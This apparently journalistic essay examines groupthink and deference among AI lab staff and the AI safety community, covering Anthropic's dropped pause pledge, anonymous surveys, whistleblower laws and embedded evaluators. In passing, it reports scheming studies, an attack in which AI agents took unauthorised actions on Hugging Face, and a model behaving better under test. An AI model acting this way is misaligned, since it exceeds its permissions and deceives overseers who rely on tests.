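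Some members of the community think people should pay less attention to these dates. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the dates frighten newcomers without helping them decide what to do. If every new model changes someone's plans, the contributor argued, the plans probably depended too much on a guess. This is sensible advice for a student choosing a degree, but a funder choosing between a two-year project and a fifteen-year one can't follow it. Participants in a LessWrong discussion agreed that very early dates get more than their share of coverage, partly because surprising predictions attract attention. A newcomer could hear the earliest dates most often even if most researchers expected later ones.

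### The charge of insularity

Some academic researchers think the whole community is too closed. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The community built its own training programmes, funders and forums, so its members can now make a career with very little contact with universities.

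The critics say one result is that a few people's enthusiasms spread too easily. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal parts) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language complained that newcomers to the subject reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. However, Anthropic's enthusiasm didn't settle the matter for everyone. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own interpretability work the week the article appeared.

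Another group of researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared this work with studies of ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. Most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that superhuman AI could arrive soon, and the critics thought such authors might over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can take serious unauthorised actions outside an artificial test, but researchers may still have misinterpreted the earlier experiments.

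The community's main defence for bypassing peer review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, because overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers who feel this way are unlikely to hear from anyone who thinks their whole approach is mistaken.

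Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which is at the centre of the network that Transformer criticises. This makes the criticism a little more credible, since the publication had a reason to be gentle. But the article relies on interviews and examples. It acknowledges that academics often date each other too, and that experts in any field tend to form closed groups. It says AI safety is especially closed off, but there is no measurement to support this.

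### Distrusting the labs by reflex

An outsider who resents the labs can make the opposite mistake and reject a view because of who holds it, which one forum commenter called "anti-deference". The commenter's example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods can lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, they may respond to his doubts by expecting AGI even sooner. The commenter also thought the community ignores whole fields it might learn from, including cognitive science and the history of technology.

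The same habit can distort how people interpret what the labs say. An outsider can reasonably give little weight to a lab's claim that its model is safe. But treating the claim as a sign of danger makes sense only if she thinks labs are more likely to make it when a model is dangerous than when it is safe. If she believes the opposite of whatever Anthropic announces, her beliefs still depend on Anthropic's announcements.

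Distrust can also lead people to misread one another. Bensinger criticised a review by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, believing MacAskill was fairly relaxed about AI and thought the leading labs were sensible. Shlegeris pointed out that the review called the risk of misaligned AI taking over "enormously important". He guessed that MacAskill put it at about 5% and considered the companies reckless. Bensinger thanked him and later published the exchange. Shlegeris thought people at MIRI often make the mistake of hearing a guarantee when someone says that things will probably be fine for a certain reason.

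### Who is more distorted?

Leo Gao, who called safety researchers' thinking at the labs "extremely distorted", said in the same discussion that LessWrong also has distortions, in roughly the opposite direction. He thought a low-distortion environment was hard to find, and recommended spending time in both places and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

Another participant distrusted this kind of reasoning, having seen people at Anthropic use it too. Anyone can feel moderate if they choose the two extremes after forming their view, or judge what is normal by the people they meet. Suppose lab staff put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and forum writers put it at 80%, so the midpoint is about 43%. If a new forum opens and its members all say 99%, the midpoint between them and the lab staff is 52%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Gao answered that he wasn't recommending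 the middle in general, and wouldn't advise anyone to divide their time between the far left and the far right. He considered LessWrong "much closer to sane", but was frustrated that some people there imitate good reasoning without understanding it.

The objection shows that a position isn't right just because it lies between two others, but it doesn't refute Gao's practical advice. Someone who has worked in both places may notice errors that each group takes for granted, and could still conclude that one group is almost entirely right.

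The participant who raised the objection guessed that distortion is much worse inside the labs, and that a careful investigator with no prior loyalties would agree. But they conceded that lab staff could make nearly the same accusation against LessWrong, leaving each side with only its prior opinion.

No published study seems to settle this by comparing the two groups directly. Researchers could start by comparing their forecasts of next year's alignment failures. If Gao is right, LessWrong regulars should predict too many failures and lab staff too few. Researchers should also ask each person which forecasts they relied on, because a hundred people who copied one lucky forecaster would all look accurate.

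A second experiment could detect bias without anyone having to know the right answer. Researchers could give the same safety report to 200 lab staff and 200 forum regulars, telling half of each group that it came from Anthropic and half that it came from a university. Suppose lab staff rate the report 7 out of 10 under Anthropic's name and 5 under the university's, while forum regulars rate it 4 and 6. The name would have changed each group's rating by two points, in opposite directions. Some change is reasonable, because readers may know something about how carefully each institution works, but the two groups can't both be right about which institution deserves more trust.

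Neither test would show who is right about the risk of catastrophe, because a group could predict next year's models very well and still be badly wrong about what much more capable systems will do.

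## What can an outsider infer when insiders all say the same thing?

Suppose a journalist asks ten employees of a lab whether its safety plan is sound, and all ten say yes. If each of them has studied the plan and feels free to criticise it, their answers should nearly settle the question. If all ten are repeating what the chief executive told them, she has learned little more than the chief executive's opinion. She usually can't tell why they agree, but each possible explanation has different implications that she may be able to check.

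### Five explanations for the same answer

Staff at a lab may all endorse its plan because the plan is sound and the evidence for it is strong. They may also agree because people who doubted the plan never joined or have since left. Some may have adopted their leaders' view out of deference, or may only express it in public. Or the company may be coordinating its message, by giving staff agreed wording or by choosing who talks to the press. Coordination doesn't require anyone to lie, because a press office can pick people who sincerely agree.

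| Explanation | What an anonymous survey would show | Reasons staff give | What happens when the lab changes its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, strong evidence | Agreement | Detailed, and convincing to outsiders who see the same evidence | Staff change their minds when the evidence changes, some of them before their leaders |
| Selection | Agreement | Their own, and often older than the job | Many keep their old view, and some leave |
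| Private deference | Agreement | Thin, or borrowed from a leader | Staff adopt the new view soon after hearing it |
| Public deference | Hidden doubts | Vague | Public statements change but private views don't |
| Coordinated messaging | Could be anything | Similar, sometimes word for word | Public statements change together |

An outsider can't use a survey to tell the first three explanations apart, because in all of them the staff mean what they say. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, a lab might hire people who already trust its leaders, and those people might then defer to the leaders on anything new.

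### What ten supporters are worth

Likelihood ratios show how much the explanation matters. Suppose an insider privately agrees with the plan with probability 0.9 if it is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. These invented numbers describe someone who is fairly good at recognising a sound plan but no better than chance at recognising a bad one.

One candid supporter then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, in favour of the plan. If ten supporters judged the plan independently, the journalist can multiply their ratios to get 1.8^10, or about 357 to 1. If she was initially 50% confident that the plan was sound, she should now be 99.7% confident.

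Now suppose that 90% of people who disagree keep quiet or pretend to agree. If the plan is sound, 10% of insiders disagree and a tenth of those say so, which gives each insider a 1% chance of dissenting publicly. If it is unsound, the chance is 5%. One person's failure to dissent is therefore about 1.04 times as likely if the plan is sound as if it is unsound (0.99 divided by 0.95). For ten people the ratio is about 1.5, which would raise the journalist's confidence that the plan is sound from 50% to only 60%.

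A public dissenter is still 5 to 1 evidence against the plan, as in a candid lab, because fear makes public dissent ten times rarer whether the plan is good or bad. The rate of dissent falls from 50% to 5% if the plan is bad and from 10% to 1% if it is good.

| What the journalist hears | Odds that the plan is sound, starting from even |
|---|---|
| Ten independent, candid supporters | 357 to 1 |
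| Nine such supporters and one dissenter | 40 to 1 |
| Ten candid supporters, five of whom rely on one shared evaluation | 34 to 1 |
| Ten candid supporters, with a 20% chance that all ten rely on one source | 4.6 to 1 |
| Ten candid supporters who all rely on one source | 1.8 to 1 |
| No public dissent from ten people, when 90% of dissenters hide it | 1.5 to 1 |
| The same, except that one of the ten dissents publicly | 1 to 3.4 |

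The rows about shared sources assume that the source is as reliable as one insider, so ten people who all rely on it provide only as much evidence as one. If the journalist thinks there is even a 1% chance that all ten rely on one source, the odds fall from 357 to 1 to about 59 to 1. They fall this far because ten independent people would all support an unsound plan only about once in a thousand times, so if the plan were unsound, a shared source would be the more likely reason for their agreement.

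Perfect agreement in a large group is suspicious for a similar reason. If a hundred people judge a plan candidly and independently, about ten should disagree with it even if it is sound, and the chance that all hundred agree is about 1 in 38,000. If nobody at a lab ever objects, that shows its staff aren't all candid and independent, though the plan may still be good.

Insiders also criticise their employers for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as a grudge or a book to sell. If 2% of insiders would do so whether or not the plan was sound, public criticism from an insider is only about 2.3 times as likely when the plan is unsound as when it is sound. If 10% would, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

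The calculation for a single dissenter assumes that the journalist picked the ten people before she knew what they would say. If she instead hears about a dissenter on the news, she needs to account for the size of the company. Under the same assumptions, a company with 5,000 employees would have about 50 public dissenters if the plan is sound and about 250 if it isn't. One dissenter is far below both numbers, which would suggest that more than 90% of those who disagree are staying silent.

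An outsider's inference would be even less reliable if labs with bad plans frightened their staff more. Suppose that 10% of insiders privately dissent from a sound plan and 50% from a bad one, but that 90% of dissenters stay silent when the plan is sound and 99% when it is bad. Each insider then has a 1% chance of dissenting publicly from a sound plan and a 0.5% chance of dissenting publicly from a bad one. A public critic would be evidence *for* the plan, at 2 to 1, because public critics would be twice as common at labs with sound plans.

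### Two worlds, or three

In 2025 a forum commenter put a similar problem to Anthropic's staff. The commenter thought some of the company's actions looked bad from outside: pushing the frontier of AI capabilities after leading people to expect that it wouldn't, misrepresenting a New York bill on AI safety, and accepting investment from Gulf states. The commenter assumed that the leaders had explained each of these to staff and convinced them.

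The commenter described two worlds in which employees would be satisfied. In one, the leaders still pursue Anthropic's mission and their explanations are true. In the other, the leaders no longer reliably pursue it, and they use their persuasiveness and access to information to convince staff that everything was for the mission. Employees are about equally likely to be satisfied in both worlds, so their satisfaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps an outsider tell which world is real. The commenter urged staff to keep both possibilities in mind and to decide in advance what they would do if they turned out to be in the second.

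The argument appeared under a long critique of Anthropic, whose author said that it wasn't the critique's point. But the author had asked a similar question in the critique, about whether staff could write down beforehand what evidence would make them leave. An employee who has done this is more likely to notice how many reassuring explanations they have accepted.

Someone who appeared to work at Anthropic replied that coordinated deception was extremely implausible, partly because the company is full of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest, and such a secret would be very hard to keep among them. They proposed a third possibility, in which the leaders mean well but some of what the company does is still bad for its mission. The leaders may have biased beliefs about what would help, or may report things selectively in an ordinary human way that doesn't feel like lying. Other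 employees may care less about the mission and get too little oversight, and some problems may slip through because the organisation is large. The critique's author said this was closer to their own view too.

The reply is convincing about conspiracy, but less convincing about whether outsiders can treat staff satisfaction as evidence. Staff who would resign over a lie have nothing to expose if their leaders sincerely believe a biased account. Staff would therefore be about as satisfied in this third world as in the other two.

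A similar argument came up in 2026, when another apparent employee wrote that easily a dozen people would quit and blow the whistle if Anthropic hid important evidence of danger to avoid regulation. The argument is strongest for secrets that many people share. If twelve people knew of such evidence and each independently had an even chance of speaking, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 1 in 4,096, compared with 1 in 2 if only one person knew.

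The pattern of a company's mistakes may be better evidence of bias than its employees' satisfaction. If the leaders' errors were random, some would cost the company business and others would help it. If nearly every surprising decision helps it grow, bias is a better explanation than chance. This test is weakened because critics collect the decisions that look self-serving. One forum participant complained that the critique was written to lower trust in Anthropic and paid too little attention to the possibility that its leaders had changed their minds. A fair list would also include decisions that cost the company money.

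### When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic changed one of its best-known safety promises in February 2026, so outsiders can compare what some of its staff said before and after. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. If a model became that capable before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which introduced an earlier revision, said Anthropic was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

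Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February and dropped its earlier promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Dario Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, citing TIME. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

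Before the change, some employees had described the pledge as firm. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance the commitments would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's probability was near zero.

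Habryka also said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. The written policy was less binding, since Anthropic could always revise it, and version 2 said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without such safeguards.

After the policy changed, Hubinger stood by his earlier comment. He said he had been answering a claim that the policy was unclear, not claiming that it would never change. He added that he had always thought such policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, that this was now extremely unlikely, and that people should expect less from such policies. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then rewrites the policy a week later and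 shares them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another employee, had marked his agreement with Hubinger's original comment. He later wrote that updating a policy is completely different from violating it, and that following the old version wouldn't have led to good outcomes. Governments had done less than he hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made almost no safety commitments. One of his red lines for the company was a serious or wilful violation of the policy. When someone asked what would count, if not this revision, he gave examples such as a knowingly misleading risk report or retaliation against an employee who reported a breach. These examples are useful because outsiders might one day be able to check whether such things had happened. But a company can easily avoid breaking its promises if it can rewrite them in advance.

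Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, which he found sad. Drake Thomas, a colleague, saw a reasonably strong moral case for refusing to impose a serious existential risk on the planet, whatever the consequences of refusing.

In Holden Karnofsky's case, the company adopted the employee's view, although he was an unusually influential employee. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a month after he joined full-time, and had led the work on the new version. He had helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, when the published proposal already included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. Habryka, though angry with Anthropic, agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent.

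The stated views of Hubinger and Hatfield-Dodds did change with the company's. Both had treated the pledge as a clear commitment, then defended a policy without it. But the staff who explained themselves did not all give the same reasons. Hubinger, Bowman and Hatfield-Dodds pointed to disappointing politics, while Karnofsky said that the change was mainly about correcting design flaws and that the political disappointment was not new.

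If he is right that it was old news, people who changed their minds because of politics could have said so well before February 2026. A dated remark from 2025 that the pledge no longer made sense would be good evidence that its author hadn't simply followed the leaders. Hubinger has a partial answer, since he could point to an earlier post where he argued that the policies needed regulation to work.

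Outsiders are a useful comparison because nobody at Anthropic could order them to agree. Habryka, a harsh critic, thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held accountable for breaking a promise. An employee who accepted the decision therefore need not have been deferring. Suppose 80% of employees who judged for themselves would endorse the change, compared with 95% of those who deferred. An endorsement would then be only weak evidence of deference, because employees who deferred would be only about 1.2 times as likely to give one.

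### A confident claim with one source

Habryka's account contains stronger evidence of deference on a narrower question. He said Anthropic employees had told him the company aimed to protect its models from hackers backed by foreign states, and would pause if it couldn't. He told them this level of security was unachievable. Many replied that he must be bad at thinking about computer security and should defer to Jason Clinton, who led security at Anthropic. They said Clinton thought the company was on track.

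If Habryka remembers this correctly, a dozen confident employees provided about as much evidence as Clinton alone, as in the example where all ten supporters rely on one source. The employees may also have misunderstood Clinton. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need that level of security within about two years. Karnofsky now says he sees no plausible way to reach it in the time available unless Anthropic pauses or restricts itself almost as severely.

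Habryka believes that the employees' confidence misled people outside the company. When people told him that America had to beat China to advanced AI, he would answer that China would steal the finished model. They often replied that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. However, another commenter, who had discussed AI security with many funders and policy staff, had never heard anyone give Anthropic's policy as a reason for their plans.

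Habryka has long criticised Anthropic, and nobody else can check most of these conversations. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, apart from Hubinger's comments. The public record therefore supports the claim that some employees described the pledge as firm, but it isn't enough to estimate how many did.

Karnofsky also admitted that Anthropic had an incentive that could affect its official statements. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by a research institute that studies AI governance, lists this incentive among Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy.

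Suppose a company under such pressure would announce that a model is below the threshold in 99% of cases where that is true and 60% of cases where it is false. The announcement would then multiply the odds that the model is below the threshold by only about 1.65. Employees don't usually volunteer that their company's risk assessments are under pressure, which makes Karnofsky's admission more credible. But the admission also supported his argument for removing the rule that caused the pressure.

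A commenter called aysja thought the admission was a reason to doubt that Anthropic could govern itself, rather than a reason to relax the rule. Aysja expected the pressure to return in other forms, because the company will still want to release its models. Karnofsky disagreed and compared this pressure to the ordinary kind people feel to avoid admitting they were wrong.

### Which signs are worth most

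Anonymous surveys are probably the best way to find out whether public agreement is real, because they reach people who would never talk to a journalist. They would be more useful if they also asked respondents whether they had studied the evidence themselves. If only 60% of those who had studied it called a model safe, compared with 95% of those who hadn't, an outsider should mostly ignore the second group. But employees on a team of six may doubt that their answers are anonymous, and the company may publish only the results it likes.

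Leaked discussion comes next, because people talking to colleagues aren't choosing their words for outsiders. The Anthropic group chat that reporters saw in September 2026 showed doubts that had not appeared in public statements. But the leaker chooses which part of a conversation to share. An employee who wants to embarrass the company may pass on three messages that criticise a release and leave out forty that defend it.

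Forecasting records can reveal a mistaken belief that everyone sincerely holds, which surveys and leaks may miss. If a lab's staff keep making the same error about next year's models, an outsider can discount their other predictions, however honest they are. But records build up slowly, and one result is weak evidence. Suppose Hubinger had put the chance of a forced pause at 40% and Habryka at 5%. If no pause happened, the result would favour Habryka by 0.95 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. If they had given the same probabilities on ten unrelated questions and none of the events had happened, the ratio would be about 99 to 1.

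Differing reasons are easier to observe, since an outsider can ask several employees why they believe something. People who reached a conclusion independently will usually stress different evidence, disagree about details and differ on what would change their minds, while people who borrowed it will often give the same few arguments. But clever people can invent good reasons for a belief after adopting it, and people who each checked the same decisive result may all give the same reason.

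Departures are hard to fake because people give up so much by leaving. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He also said he was leaving the AI industry, as Stanciuc reported, so he wasn't criticising the company to please a rival employer. But departures are rare, and people leave for many reasons they don't explain. Departures also make the views of the remaining staff more uniform. If thirty of a lab's hundred safety researchers think its plan is reckless and twenty of them resign, the share of doubters falls from 30% to 12.5% even though nobody has changed their mind.

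Dissent on small matters is the weakest of these signs, though it is often the easiest to find. An employee who publicly criticises her company's hiring or its latest product shows that she can disagree and keep her job. Her support for its safety plan is therefore slightly stronger evidence than support from someone who praises everything. But a company that tolerates complaints about its products may still punish complaints about its safety. An employee may also be able to judge a product she uses every day but still take her leaders' word on the risk of catastrophe.

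## What would reduce the damage?

An anonymous survey can inform outsiders, and it may also lead some employees to speak if they learn from it that their colleagues share their doubts. But it would not help employees who have sincerely adopted their leaders' view, since they have no doubts to report. Most of the proposed remedies help with only one of these two kinds of deference, and some help with neither.

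| Remedy | Private deference | Public deference |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff polls | No effect | Reveal hidden doubts |
| Collecting estimates before a discussion | Helps if staff haven't yet heard the leader's view | Helps if the estimates are anonymous |
| An appointed internal critic | Little effect | Little effect |
| Colleagues who sincerely disagree | Give others a reason to think again | Make it easier for others to object |
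| Whistleblower laws | No effect | Protect some warnings of danger, but not ordinary disagreement |
| Evaluators working inside the lab | No direct effect, though outsiders need to trust staff less | Help if staff can talk to them safely |
| Outside pressure | Supplies arguments that leaders don't | Could make dissent easier or harder |
| Leaving the judgement to someone less conflicted | Changes whom staff defer to | No effect |

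### Asking people before they hear each other

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested what happens when people learn what others privately think (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). Most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

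A lab employee who criticises her company may have more to lose than these men did, so a poll might change less at a lab. It could also backfire if it showed that only 5% of staff shared her doubts, because she would then have more reason to keep quiet.

Employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity can still answer safely if the poll uses *randomised response*. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Should we have delayed our last release?" Anyone who gets heads says yes, and anyone who gets tails tells the truth. A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether it came from the coin. If 65 of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them probably got heads, so about 15 of the other 50, or 30%, meant it. The coin raises the margin of error from about 9 percentage points to about 19, but a large lab could reduce it to about 6 by asking 1,000 people.

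Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed randomised response in 2005. In six studies where researchers already knew the true answers, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. Randomised response therefore makes people somewhat more honest, but many still lie.

A poll also needs good questions. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey about how people used Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

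In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give their estimates and opinions separately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Nobody knows which answer is the boss's, so nobody can defer to it or agree with it to please her.

A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong later compared Delphi with face-to-face meetings on ten factual questions. Delphi did better on two and about equally well on the other eight, so its advantage over an ordinary meeting may be small.

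The feedback the organiser sends round also matters. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only a statistical summary, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. This fits the cascade model, in which people go wrong because they see each other's choices without the evidence behind them.

The Delphi method may not settle much about catastrophic risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and practised forecasters to debate such risks for months and revise their estimates. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, while the forecasters' was 0.38%. But a lab that ran a similar exercise would at least find out whether its staff disagreed this much. It would need to collect the first-round answers before the chief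 executive gave a view, and keep them, since they are the closest it will get to independent impressions.

### A critic by appointment

A company can also appoint someone to argue against its plans, a role known as *devil's advocate*. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In each of their groups, one person argued for a minority position. In some groups that person sincerely held it. The other groups knew that the person had been asked to play devil's advocate. Some of these groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position, some knew that she disagreed, and some didn't know what she really thought.

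Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did. A devil's advocate was less effective even when she believed her own case, so the role itself seems to have weakened her arguments. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side.

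Devil's advocates can still be better than nothing. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But in a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

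A lab that appoints an internal critic should choose someone who already disagrees, and should expect colleagues to discount her objections if they think she is paid to make them. She will probably be more persuasive if she can run experiments. Anthropic, for example, has a team that stress-tests its alignment methods, and it is hard for colleagues to dismiss a test as role play when it breaks one of those methods.

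Sincere dissenters can help even if they are wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups a hidden profile, a problem that members can solve only by pooling what each of them knows. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never found the right answer. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did significantly better, even if none of them had preferred the right answer, mainly because they discussed the facts more intensively. This is an argument for hiring people who doubt a lab's strategy. But few such people apply, and those who join may have to work on plans they think are harmful.

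### Laws that protect warnings

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

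The signatories gave few details about the risks that worried them. Platformer noted that Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint to The New York Times, about a version of GPT-4 that some employees believed Microsoft had released in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer said confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, outsiders could not tell a serious warning from a vague one.

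The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are inadequate because they mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and no law yet covers many of the risks from AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this problem. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

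SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company, but not to newspapers. An engineer who builds training software and notices a danger would have to rely on other laws.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people. It would forbid companies nationwide from punishing employees who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability could be a weakness that lets a foreign country steal a model. Violations include breaking federal law and failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. But in June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, which had received it in May 2025, and only one of the committee's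 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had written to the chairman in support.

Neither measure would do much for an employee who thinks her company is moving too fast. She can't name a specific danger, because she objects to the whole strategy. Many of the views Nate Soares wanted lab researchers to express are of this kind, and so is most of what employees said publicly in September 2026.

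A law that protected all such disagreement would be hard to write. A company has good reasons to remove a spokesperson who contradicts it in every interview, and an employee facing dismissal for poor work could protect herself by criticising the company's strategy. A narrower rule might protect an employee who states opinions about risk as her own and reveals nothing confidential. Managers could still deny her promotions without anyone being able to prove why.

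### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders would have less need to trust employees if they could check the evidence themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. So far, Anthropic has come much closer to keeping the promise.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work with this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs permission to publish.

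A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
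|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; others only with OpenAI's knowledge | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

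The detail about Anthropic's staff comes from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses that it is allowed to explain publicly what it couldn't investigate. That right is valuable because readers of a favourable report can then see how much it leaves out.

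OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. TheZvi still welcomed the projects because OpenAI started them voluntarily.

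Restrictions on talking to staff matter most for groupthink. If one engineer has noticed that a model behaves better during tests, an evaluator may not find out unless the engineer feels free to say so. Apollo can't publish what it learns from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

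OpenAI's firing of three employees in October makes such conversations riskier. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but nervous employees may avoid evaluators either way.

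*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, recommends a much more demanding arrangement than a six-week visit. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to raise urgent problems.

Some evidence already suggests that outside review can correct a lab. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it disagreed that the evidence adequately supported the company's conclusion about the risks from AI doing AI research. Anthropic's staff may have known of the same weaknesses, but the public learned about them from METR.

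However, evaluators can make the same mistakes as the people they check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings outside the test. If a lab and its evaluator both rely on a misleading test, their agreement is a correlated error. Evaluators may also be short of time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes. One of them said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a reason to be critical.)

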